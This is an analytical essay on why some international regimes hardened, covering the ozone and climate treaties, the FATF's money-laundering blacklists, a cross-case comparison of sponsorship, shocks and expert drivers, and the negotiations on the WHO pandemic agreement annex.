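In May 1985, two months after the Vienna signing, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the world was "struck with fear" by the discovery and credits public awareness of the hole with bringing leaders together. Bauer writes that the discovery gave supporters of a CFC ban a "smoking gun" to use with sceptical conservative governments in West Germany and Britain.

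Benedick disagreed. In testimony to a Senate committee, Benedick (2005) called the protocol preventive action against dangers that rested on theories, and said it "was not a response to harmful developments or events". (Oddly, Bauer cites Benedick's memoir among the works that stress the hole.)

The dates partly support Benedick. Negotiators had been discussing controls since 1983, and in September 1987 scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole. The atmospheric models that the negotiators relied on had not predicted it. But the talks had produced no limits before the hole was discovered, and they produced a treaty 28 months afterward. Voters were frightened, and politicians could respond to that fear before scientists had proven the cause.

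The shock of the ozone hole had a clearer effect on the later cuts. Two weeks after the Montreal signing, scientists who had flown instruments through the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the populated north as well. DuPont accepted a phase-out that month, and Britain, which had resisted deep cuts in 1987, hosted the 1990 meeting that agreed to end production. The hole may only have contributed to the original treaty, but the evidence about its cause explains much of why governments replaced a 50 percent cut with a ban within three years.

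### Climate: binding targets, then softer ones

Climate change reached governments' agendas just after the Montreal Protocol. When UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up a scientific panel on it in 1988, the United States wanted governments to control the panel. In 1990 the UN General Assembly took charge of the treaty negotiations instead of leaving them to UNEP, so Tolba did not get the role he had played on ozone. An official from the UN's trade and development body built a new team to support the talks.

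The resulting UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) committed members to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding because the United States would not accept one that was. The Senate then approved the convention by 92 votes to none, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and the United States became the first industrial country to ratify it.

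The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 looked more like Montreal. It gave each industrial country a binding limit for 2008–2012, on average about 5 percent below 1990 levels. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by 6 percent could emit 94 million tonnes a year, or 470 million over the five years. If it emitted 500 million, it could buy spare allowances from other countries to cover the extra 30 million. Otherwise, it would lose 39 million tonnes from its next allowance, the excess plus a 30 percent penalty. A committee with an enforcement branch decided such cases.

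Kyoto set no emissions limits for developing countries. Five months before the protocol was agreed, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any deal that bound the United States without also committing developing countries. President Clinton signed anyway but never sent the protocol to the Senate, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it.

Kyoto survived because the European Union took over as its sponsor. The protocol needed ratification by countries with 55 percent of the industrial world's 1990 emissions, and without the United States, Russia had to ratify to reach that threshold. In 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and Russia ratified Kyoto later that year. But the EU could not keep other countries bound by targets. Canada, which was far above its emissions limit, withdrew before anyone could penalise it. Japan and Russia took no targets for the second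 period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created those targets took legal effect on the last day of the period.

Governments tried and failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in 2009. A new agreement became possible in November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced targets in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. This answered the US Senate's old complaint that China was doing nothing, and it gave other developing countries less reason to refuse. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 also adopted the two leaders' wording on how responsibilities differ between countries.

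American law shaped the Paris Agreement as well. Obama did not want to send the agreement to a hostile Senate, so it could not contain binding emission targets. Shortly before the final session, American officials noticed that the draft used "shall" where they had expected "should" in the clause on rich countries' economy-wide targets. A member of the climate secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction, and ministers adopted the agreement within minutes.

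| | Convention (1992) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to cut emissions | A non-binding aim for rich countries | Binding limits for rich countries | Every member must submit a plan, but has no legal duty to achieve its target |
| Form of the targets | One loosely worded goal | A percentage for each country, counted in the same way | Each country chooses its own |
| Reporting | Regular for rich countries, looser for others | More detailed for rich countries | Every two years for nearly all members, with expert review |
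| If a country fails | No penalty | Enforcement branch can reduce its next allowance | A committee can advise but not punish |

For a country like Japan, the obligation to cut emissions weakened between Kyoto and Paris. Delegation also fell, because a committee could no longer penalise such a country. But the reporting rules became more precise and spread to almost every country. China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto, now have to submit a plan every five years and explain how they are carrying it out. Whether the climate system hardened in 2015 therefore depends on the measure and the country.

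### American exits and returns

President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought it back early the next year on 30 days' notice. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). Because Paris set no binding targets, Obama could join without the Senate, and his successors could leave or rejoin just as freely.

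Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 covered the 1992 convention and the scientific panel, but not the ozone treaties. No other country had announced that it was leaving the convention. The UN received the formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still legally a member of the convention, but not of the Paris Agreement. It has stopped reporting its emissions and paying its share of the secretariat's core budget, normally about 22 percent. The philanthropist Michael Bloomberg has promised to help cover the gap.

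Lawyers disagree about how easily a later president could return. Some think the Senate's 1992 vote still counts, while others expect that a new two-thirds majority will be needed. At the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, visiting American politicians promised that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

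The remaining members have kept the system running. Joanna Depledge, a specialist on the negotiations, told Carbon Brief that cooperation would not collapse, although an American exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat. But countries at the Antalya conference failed to agree on its main text. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or raising climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, had warned that agreement might be harder without the United States to broker it.

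The United States has also used its power outside the convention to oppose new climate rules. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that supported a plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan.

### Two secretariats

The ozone secretariat had only 18 people when Bauer studied it, and it spent most of its budget on conferences. Its officials gained influence because they knew the increasingly complicated rules better than most delegates. They drafted decisions and helped national officials with their reports. Bauer rates their overall influence as moderate.

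The climate secretariat has far more staff. It grew from 44 people and about $5 million a year in 1996 to around 500 people and $90 million two decades later. Yet Busch (2009), in *The climate secretariat*, found that it had no political influence of its own. Powerful governments feared that a far-reaching agreement would hurt their economies, so they gave the staff a narrow mandate and watched them closely, which Busch called a "straitjacket".

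The secretariat gained some freedom to act after the failure in Copenhagen, according to Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change Secretariat as an orchestrator*. Its head, Christiana Figueres, began to work with cities, companies and campaign groups, hoping their example would push governments to do more. One scheme gave awards to successful local projects. The secretariat's mandate would not have covered the cost, so her team raised money from foundations, including those of the Gates and Rockefeller families. The staff also ran a public register of climate promises, which listed 12,549 by early 2017.

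The secretariat did expand its mandate, but this produced little hardening. The promises on the register were voluntary, and the secretariat could not enforce them. Hickmann and colleagues think the resulting momentum helped governments reach agreement in Paris, but they rely partly on 17 interviews with the secretariat's staff and people close to it. The American and Chinese announcement explains more of what the agreement contains. An updated version of the study, *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies* (2024), does not claim that the secretariat substantially altered climate politics.

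### Why climate did not get ozone-style enforcement

Scientific uncertainty does not explain the difference. Governments agreed to halve CFCs before anyone had proved that these chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, and they dropped binding emission targets after decades of growing evidence about warming.

Cost explains much more. Few companies made CFCs, and several could also make the substitutes. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and many countries and companies depend on selling them. Paying poorer countries to switch was also affordable for ozone. The ozone fund needs an estimated $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). At Antalya, governments could not agree on a proposed target of $120 billion for climate adaptation alone.

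Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) provide a good test of this explanation. They replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and they warm the climate but do not harm ozone. In 2016, less than a year after Paris, governments added them to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, with binding cuts and trade limits. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with support from American manufacturers. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments were evidently willing to accept hard rules on a climate problem when a few industries caused it and could sell an alternative.

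Trade limits are harder to apply to carbon dioxide, because almost every product takes energy to make. A member of the ozone treaty can refuse to buy CFCs with little harm to itself, but a ban on goods made with fossil fuels would stop most trade. The EU began to apply a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods in 2026, but under its own law.

Climate disasters have been frequent and often terrible, but none has shown the need for one particular rule as clearly as the ozone hole showed the need to restrict CFCs. The United States did not join the Kyoto Protocol even after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005. The climate convention's members have also never agreed on general voting rules, so they usually need consensus even when a disaster has made most of them willing to act.

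The ozone rules became much stronger than the climate rules mainly because the United States backed binding limits on a few replaceable chemicals but refused or abandoned such limits on fossil fuels. American power and industry made the ozone agreement possible, and the ozone hole and UN staff helped speed it up.

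## Money laundering from 1989: the Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering means disguising the origin of criminal money so that its owner can use it openly. In 1986 the United States became the first country to make it a crime, as part of its war on drugs. Julia Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that American officials did not stop at a domestic law because drug traffickers could use banks in other countries, which would give those banks an advantage over American ones. A similar fear of foreign competition had led the United States to demand common capital rules for banks.

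At the G7's Toronto summit in June 1988, the Americans proposed an international task force on the drug trade. The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. It had 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries. The leaders gave it a one-year mandate to study how criminals laundered money and to recommend measures against it.

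In 1990 the FATF issued Forty Recommendations on criminal law, banking and cooperation between governments. They drew little on research. *Evolving Phenomenon* (Börekci Şahan, 2025) cites an account that traces them to the experience and wish lists of a small group of experts.

The FATF still has no founding treaty, and its mandate creates no legal rights or duties. Members decided in 1991 to keep it informal so that they could change the rules quickly. Yet its network covered 205 countries and territories by 2019, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an anniversary history. Most of these belong to one of nine regional bodies that are modelled on the FATF and promise to apply its standards. The FATF has only about forty full members, and they make the rules.

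### From a recommendation to a new law

The FATF's standards call for a law that punishes anyone who pays for a terrorist attack, and also anyone who pays a terrorist's rent between attacks.

About once every ten years, experts from other governments and international organisations check the country's laws against a handbook of nearly 200 pages and then visit. They rate the country on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and would probably rate its law on terrorist financing only partially compliant. Since 2013 they have also judged whether the laws work in practice. The task force's members discuss the experts' report and publish it.

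A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for public listing, but it first gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, the members can put it on the "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses. The "black list" is for countries that do not cooperate. In the worst cases, the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures, such as making their banks restrict transactions with the country. By 2024 it had asked for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

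Banks may respond to a grey listing even though it does not require them to do anything, because regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and breaches of sanctions. Banks therefore score each customer's risk, based partly on the customer's country, and the FATF's list is a convenient source for those scores. A bank in Frankfurt might ask more questions about every payment to the listed country, or stop dealing with banks there.

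The country's own banks may then lobby for stricter regulation, because reform is the only way off the list. Morse found that banking associations often warned governments about the danger before senior politicians had heard of the FATF. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform.

This is market-access pressure, which makes entry to a large market depend on meeting a standard, and it gives the FATF some delegated authority. The FATF's rules have also become very precise, but their legal force is still low, with one exception. In 2019 the UN Security Council required countries to do what the FATF's standards already called for and criminalise terrorist financing even when the money has no link to a specific attack.

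### What the dates show

| Date | What the FATF gained | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A one-year mandate on drug money | American proposal to the G7 in 1988 |
| June 2000 | Its first blacklist | G7 request in 1999 |
| October 2001 | Standards on terrorist financing | Attacks of 11 September, then a G7 request on 6 October |
| February 2010 | The current system of lists | Financial crisis of 2008, then a G20 request in September 2009 |
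| February 2012 | Standards on money for weapons of mass destruction | G7 request in 2008, mainly over Iran |
| April 2019 | An open-ended mandate, starting in 2020 | Three decades of renewals, for up to eight years at a time |

In its early years the FATF relied on peer pressure, and its members rejected the idea of a blacklist. They changed their minds in the late 1990s, when the G7 wanted action against offshore financial centres and other places with weak rules. The FATF drew up 25 criteria and in June 2000 named 15 jurisdictions, including Russia, and said banks should give special attention to customers from them. Russia reformed its laws and became a member in 2003. The blacklist appeared 15 months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they cannot explain why the FATF began to put pressure on non-members.

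The attacks of 11 September 2001 explain why the FATF took on terrorism so quickly. They cost al-Qaeda an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and most of the money for the hijackers moved through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged. Seven weeks later, the FATF met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing. It had existing measures to work from. A 1999 UN convention already dealt with the subject, though few countries had joined it, and many of the recommendations resembled measures that the Security Council had ordered on 28 September. Governments had also moved fast after Chernobyl because drafts on nuclear accidents already existed.

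The Patriot Act of October 2001 also gave the US Treasury new power to impose "special measures" on foreign countries and banks that it considers a money-laundering concern, according to a timeline by the department's FinCEN bureau, *Significant International AMLCFT Events*. American sanctions can make it hard to tell how much an FATF listing achieved. The Pacific island of Nauru complied with the FATF's demands after a listing, but it was also under an American embargo.

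The attacks did much less to change national laws. Fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001, and many of the laws that governments passed soon afterwards had large gaps. By 2009 only about 20 countries had strong laws, but about six years later more than 100 did, so most of the change came after the new lists began in 2010. The 2008 financial crisis had little to do with money laundering, but it had made leaders more willing to tighten financial rules in general, and the G20 used the opportunity.

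A later wave of terrorism also helped strengthen the FATF. In 2015, as attacks by the Islamic State group and others spread, the FATF examined the terrorist-financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, and 96 countries then passed new laws. The FATF received an open-ended mandate in 2019, though no comparable emergency had preceded it. The United States held the FATF's presidency at the time and counted the new mandate among its achievements.

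### Does a listing work, and do banks make it work?

Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listings work because banks move money away from listed countries. Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws on terrorist financing. In 2009, about 20 percent of the countries that the FATF would never list had such a law, compared with none of those it would list. After 60 months, an unlisted country had roughly a 25 percent chance of having one, while almost every listed country did. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one.

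That difference is very large, especially since the listed countries started out behind. But fixing the law is usually a condition for leaving the list, so the result shows that the threat works, but not why. Ministers might have acted out of embarrassment, or because American diplomats pressured them. Morse's best evidence that banks matter is that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking was most important. Germany and Brazil, which were not on the list, took longer than some countries that were.

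Morse also studied lending between banks, using quarterly data for 2010–2015, and found that a listing was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in cross-border bank liabilities. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance 2021) disputes that markets enforce the lists. Gaps in the economic data had cut Morse's sample to 656 observations from ten countries. In a simpler model with 2,680 observations, the fall is less than 3 percent and could easily be due to chance. Banks can also buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, which give them better information than the list does.

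In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) looked for sudden changes in financial flows around the dates when the FATF published its decisions. They also compared longer periods while controlling for many economic conditions. They found that inflows from abroad fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP when a country was listed. For a country that produces $20 billion a quarter, that is $260 million to $520 million. Only 40 to 70 percent of the drop reversed after the country left the list. They also cite a study of payment messages in which listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments.

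The losses were concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries that trade heavily, which may be one reason broader averages show so little. I find the newer study more convincing on whether listing causes losses, because it separates the effect of publication from what banks had already done during the review. But even if the losses were small, fear of being listed could still lead governments to change their laws. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect was like "a gun to the head".

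### Laws on paper

Getting a law passed is easier than getting banks to follow it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that about 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked records showed that bankers at HSBC's Swiss arm had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson tested banks more directly by approaching them around the world as fictitious customers, with details that should have made the banks suspicious. Many banks still offered their services, and those in leading financial centres were among the worst. The FATF's rules are therefore weakly enforced even in some of the countries that did most to spread them.

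The FATF admitted in its anniversary history that many countries had taken a "tick-box approach". It had not yet found any country that was highly effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. Nobody has reliable figures on how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to know whether regulation has reduced the amount.

Terrorist attacks are easier to count. Morse finds that countries have fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting comprehensive laws on terrorist financing, but warns that they may have taken other precautions at the same time. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, however, reports preliminary results showing terrorism still rising three years after a listing, possibly because countries with a growing terrorism problem are more likely to be listed.

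The lists can also hurt people who have nothing to do with crime. Some banks have stopped serving poor or fragile countries because the business earns too little to justify the checks. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, although stricter capital rules are part of the reason.

### National experts and a small secretariat

Rodriguez Toribio (2022), in *Shades of (in)formality*, a thesis that draws on FATF documents and 21 interviews, finds that the FATF's powerful members formalised its rules and monitoring the most. They kept enforcement, membership, decision-making and the secretariat less formal because they would have lost more control by formalising them.

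According to Rodriguez Toribio, these members accepted more formality when the range of their preferences changed, when they needed technical expertise they had not expected to need, and when experience showed that formal arrangements worked better. Terrorist financing probably created a need for new expertise. Officials who had spent a decade tracing the profits of drug sales now had to look for small sums, often from legal sources, that would pay for a future crime.

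Most of that expertise came from national ministries, police forces and regulators. The secretariat had three full-time staff when it began and about 50 by 2019. It supports the meetings, where some 700 officials work through about 180 papers in a typical week. Supporting this work gives the staff some influence over the details, but the members' plenary adopts the standards and decides which countries to list, and ministers approve the mandate.

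Experts sometimes widened the rules without waiting for a crisis. The FATF published a study of the risks of virtual currencies in 2014, then issued guidance, and in 2018 extended its standards to cover these currencies. But most of the larger steps, including both systems of lists and the move into terrorist financing, came after requests from the G7 or G20, and none began with the secretariat.

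Börekci Şahan, who once headed Turkey's delegation, complains that the United States and the G7 dominated meetings at other members' expense. This is not a neutral account, because the FATF threatened to suspend Turkey for being slow to change its laws. But the dates of the G7's requests support the complaint.

The FATF began a fifth round of reviews in late 2025, which will take nearly six years and put more emphasis on whether laws work in practice. It was still revising its lists in early 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FATF updates list of jurisdictions with anti-money laundering* (2026). American and G7 pressure did most to turn a temporary task force into a strong institution. The attacks of 11 September widened its mandate, and national experts wrote most of its rules.

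## What the cases show side by side, and what studies of many organisations add

The histories of trade, nuclear inspection, banking, ozone and money laundering contain about twelve main hardening steps. The last column of the table names the driver whose absence would most likely have prevented the step or delayed it for years. Where a second driver follows in brackets, a reasonable reader could choose that one instead. (The Kyoto Protocol's emission limits are missing because hardening has to last, and they didn't.)

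| Date | What hardened | Sponsor's action | Shock, and time since | Secretariat and other experts | Most necessary driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Compulsory nuclear inspections for most countries | US and Soviet Union led the drafting | None | Small role for staff | Sponsorship |
| 1978 | Supervision of a bank's worldwide business as a whole | None | None directly | National supervisors proposed it | Experts |
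| 1986 | Duty to report nuclear accidents | None | Chernobyl, 5 months | Experts at the IAEA had guidelines ready | Shock |
| 1987 | Limits on CFCs | US pressed for deep cuts | Ozone hole, 28 months | UNEP's head brokered the compromise | Sponsorship (or shock) |
| 1988 | 8 percent capital rule for banks | US and Britain threatened to impose their own standard | Latin American debt crisis, 6 years | Supervisors supplied the method | Sponsorship (or shock) |
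| 1990 | Ban on CFCs, with a fund | US dropped its opposition to the fund | Proof of what caused the hole, under 3 years | Scientists supplied the evidence | Shock (or sponsorship) |
| 1995 | Binding trade rulings | US sanctions, then a US–European ultimatum | None | A trade lawyer and the GATT's head supplied drafts | Sponsorship |
| 1997 | Wider nuclear inspections | US gave intelligence and money | Discoveries in Iraq, 6 years | IAEA staff designed the measures | Shock |
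| 2000 | First money-laundering blacklist | G7 request | None | National experts wrote the criteria | Sponsorship |
| 2001 | Standards on terrorist financing | G7 request | 11 September attacks, 7 weeks | National experts adapted existing measures | Shock (or sponsorship) |
| 2009–10 | Financial Stability Board and Basel III | G20 decision; US and Britain wanted high capital | Lehman's failure, 6 to 27 months | Supervisors wrote the rules | Shock (or sponsorship) |
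| 2010 | Current money-laundering lists | G20 request | Lehman's failure, 17 months | National experts run the reviews | Sponsorship (or shock) |

Sponsorship ranks first in six of the twelve steps, shocks in five and experts in one, but six of these judgements are close. If every close call went to sponsorship, it would lead shocks by nine to two, and if every one went to shocks, they would lead by eight to three. The low score for secretariats is more certain, because even the one step that experts achieved largely on their own was the work of national officials rather than secretariat staff.

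Where it is hard to tell whether the crisis or the sponsor mattered more, the reason is often that the crisis changed what the sponsor wanted. Congress might never have asked for foreign banks to hold more capital without the debt crisis, and the crisis might have led only to more reports from Basel if Congress had not stepped in. Which of the two appears decisive depends partly on how far back the analysis begins.

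### The four tests

A sponsor acted before the hardening in ten of the twelve steps, and a shock came before it in eight. This first test doesn't separate the drivers well, because large states are nearly always pressing for something and a long enough search will usually find a crisis.

The cases are more useful for testing whether shocks and sponsors are necessary. Four steps had no obvious shock behind them, so shocks are not necessary. Two had no sponsor, but neither required much of governments. One obliged them to warn their neighbours about a nuclear accident, and the other had supervisors add up a bank's accounts differently. The great powers only had to consent to these. Every step that put heavy burdens on reluctant governments had a sponsor.

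None of the drivers is sufficient on its own. No comparable rules followed Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the near-collapse of a giant hedge fund in 1998, the Fukushima accident or the American bank failures of 2023. The United States backed the IAEA for over thirty years before anyone closed the gap in its inspections. Bank supervisors discussed risky lending to developing countries for six years without limiting any of it.

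The remaining test is which driver shaped the content, and experts had the most influence. They supplied most of the text or the method in nearly every step. International staff played that role much less often. The clearest examples are the ozone talks, the WTO agreement and the nuclear protocol of 1997, and in all three a sponsor or a shock had already made governments want a text.

### Opportunity, text and compliance

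The drivers look less like competing explanations once the part each one played is separated. Crises mostly created the opportunity for change, and how long governments then took to act depended heavily on whether someone had a text ready. They acted within months of Chernobyl and the attacks of 2001, when they could adapt existing measures, but took about six years after Mexico's debt announcement and the discoveries in Iraq, when they still had to agree on a method.

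In ozone, banking and money laundering, outsiders complied mostly because staying out threatened their access to markets. The 1997 nuclear protocol carries no such penalty, and several countries have never joined. A sponsor therefore seems to matter most at the end of the process, when someone has to bring in reluctant countries.

These twelve steps are not all independent pieces of evidence, because the United States was involved in most of them and the last two rows involve the same crisis.

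### How often do informal bodies become formal?

The comparison is biased because it selects bodies that became strong. One success without a sponsor is enough to show that sponsors aren't always necessary, but successes alone can't show how often sponsors, shocks or staff fail to produce a strong institution. The shocks described above that failed to do so help a little, though they come from the same few fields.

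Daugirdas and Linos (2023) illustrate the problem. They studied a group of international networks that admirers had once praised as faster than traditional organisations, including the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Forum and the FATF. Using legal documents and interviews with a dozen negotiators and staff, they found that many of these networks had since sought the features of traditional organisations, such as a broader membership. A reader could easily conclude from this that informal bodies normally harden with age.

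*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) covers a much wider sample and gives a different impression. It identifies 149 bodies created since 1815 in which ministers, ambassadors or other senior officials from at least three states met repeatedly, without a treaty or a secretariat, and records what had happened to each by 2017.

| Fate by 2017 | Bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still without a treaty or secretariat | 94 | 63% |
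| Gained a secretariat only | 21 | 14% |
| Gained a treaty only | 4 | 3% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
| Ended without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

So about a quarter became more formal, and only one in fourteen became fully formal. Those that became fully formal took more than twenty years on average. That average is a little misleading because one of the eleven cases, the Inter-American System of States, took 122 years to become the Organization of American States, which alone adds about eleven years to it.

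The true share could be lower than a quarter. Vabulas and Snidal warn that they were more likely to find well-established bodies with many members and an internet presence, so they probably missed some that met a few times and faded away. The share could also be higher, because the 94 bodies that remain informal were only 19 years old on average, and some may still become formal.

A body can also harden without becoming formal, as the FATF did when it built up its rules and lists without ever getting a treaty. The figures are best treated as rough evidence that most informal bodies stay as they are.

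Governments often seem to prefer informality, particularly on security. Security is the main business of 32 percent of the informal bodies in the sample but only 4 percent of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal attribute this to governments' wish to protect their freedom of action and their secrets. Even in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a formal security agreement, the two main sponsors exempted themselves from the compulsory inspections.

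Informal bodies may make up as much as a third of all active intergovernmental organisations (Roger 2016, *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*). Roger's later book, *The Origins of Informality*, traces their spread mainly to politics inside powerful states. Leaders who face a hostile legislature prefer agreements that need no ratification, and independent regulators like to deal directly with their counterparts abroad. President Obama's insistence on keeping binding emission targets out of the Paris Agreement fits this account well. A sponsoring state's constitution can keep an international body weak even when that state's president wants it to be strong.

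*The new terrain of global governance*, which maps the memberships of 195 countries, also gives a figure of one third. But it finds that informal and formal organisations have similar numbers of members, whereas Vabulas and Snidal count an average of 24 in informal bodies and 37 in formal ones. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, since the newer dataset includes any organisation that states founded with a non-binding document.

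### What larger samples say about staff

Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* offers the best statistical case for the influence of international officials. It studies how the staff of existing organisations help to design new ones. According to Busby's review, Johnson sorted a random sample of 180 organisations by whether states had created them alone or with help from these staff. Staff had taken part in between 55 and 80 percent of those created since the 1950s.

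In *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a summary for a political science blog, Johnson reports that bodies that staff helped design are less likely to give states vetoes and other formal means of control. Prominent examples include the UN Development Programme and the UN's scientific panel on climate change.

This is evidence that officials can get states to delegate more to a new body while its rules are still unsettled. It is weaker evidence that officials cause the body's independence, because governments may invite them to help mainly on subjects where they don't mind losing some control. Johnson expects founding states to insulate a body less from their control when the issue matters greatly to them, as security does, and to need officials' help less when they have plenty of expertise of their own. Both conditions apply to several of the twelve steps above.

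Covid-19 let researchers compare how different organisations responded to the same shock at the same time. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, searched the websites of 75 major organisations for responses to the pandemic between March and June 2020. They scored each organisation from 0 (no response) to 5 (new tasks and new policy instruments). Twenty-two did nothing or only issued statements, 35 worked within their existing tasks and tools, and 18 went further. The WTO updated some trade statistics, for example, while the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe began providing humanitarian aid.

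Staff size was one of the best predictors. An organisation with ten times as many staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond at all. Neither larger budgets, politically experienced leaders nor having both the United States and China as members made a clear difference, though Debre and Dijkstra call shared membership a crude measure of rivalry.

These results are evidence of mandate expansion but provide little evidence of hardening. New tasks do not bind anybody, and four months is too short to see whether governments later turned them into rules. The results may also reflect better websites at organisations with more staff. Staff also often used the emergency to promote what they already believed. *Global social policy ideas in the COVID-19 crisis* finds that the pandemic mostly reinforced the existing views of four organisations, including the WHO and the World Bank.

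A newer study follows staff over a longer period. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, collected 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024 and used a language model to classify the work they described. Liu then compared hiring before and after two events, the Paris climate talks of 2015 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The comparison covered organisations whose largest economy had made the issue a priority, organisations whose largest economy had not, and a control group with little connection to the issue. (For AI, the controls included the UN's programme on HIV/AIDS.)

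Organisations moved into the new field only when their leading member cared about it, and they retreated when that member lost interest. For example, bodies dominated by the United States cut back their climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

Liu also interviewed 14 people with experience in 11 organisations. They described senior officials guessing what the leading state would want next and hiring accordingly. The officials sometimes went too far. In 2023, for example, an American official told the IMF that it should not try to be an expert on climate. If Liu is right, staff initiative and great-power backing are hard to separate as drivers, because ambitious officials look for work that their organisation's most important member will support. Debre and Dijkstra's finding that rivalry made no difference can still hold for an emergency lasting a few months, when governments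 had little time to interfere.

### Covid-19 and the pandemic agreement

Covid-19 was a far larger shock than any in the table. It killed millions of people and exposed a specific failure: rich countries bought several times the vaccine they needed while poorer ones waited. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement in May 2025, just over five years after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

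They managed this by putting off the hardest part, as NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains. Countries still have to agree on an annex that sets out how they will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement cannot operate without this annex, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

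Suppose a laboratory in Ghana finds a new virus. Rich countries want it to put the genetic sequence into an open database within days, as Chinese scientists did in January 2020, so that vaccine work can start immediately. Many poorer countries want companies to sign a contract first, promising a share of whatever they make. Rich countries have accepted that 20 percent of the vaccines produced in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO, but they don't want to make this a condition of seeing the data, because they say it would slow research when speed matters most.

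African governments have proposed keeping samples and data in national or regional centres. Under this plan, a manufacturer would sign one agreement with the centre and another with the WHO. James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, has suggested a compromise that would leave the data open but require a company to sign a contract before selling the resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that by then the company could refuse to sign.

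Nine rounds of talks between July 2025 and November 2026 failed to settle the annex, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress in the latest round (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March. They aim to have a text for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

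The United States has left the WHO and is signing its own deals with individual countries. Some of these deals exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told NPR that they could undermine the shared system. A country that already sends its samples to Washington in return for aid has less to gain from the annex and less to bargain with.

The talks had already missed their first deadline in May 2024, while the United States was still taking part, so the American exit does not fully explain the delay. The content of the deal probably matters as much. On bank capital and money laundering, the United States pushed other countries towards rules it already wanted for itself. Under the pandemic annex, rich countries would put new obligations on their own drug companies, so the states best able to sponsor it have the least reason to do so. The ozone fund posed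 a similar problem on a smaller scale, and the United States resisted that too before giving way.

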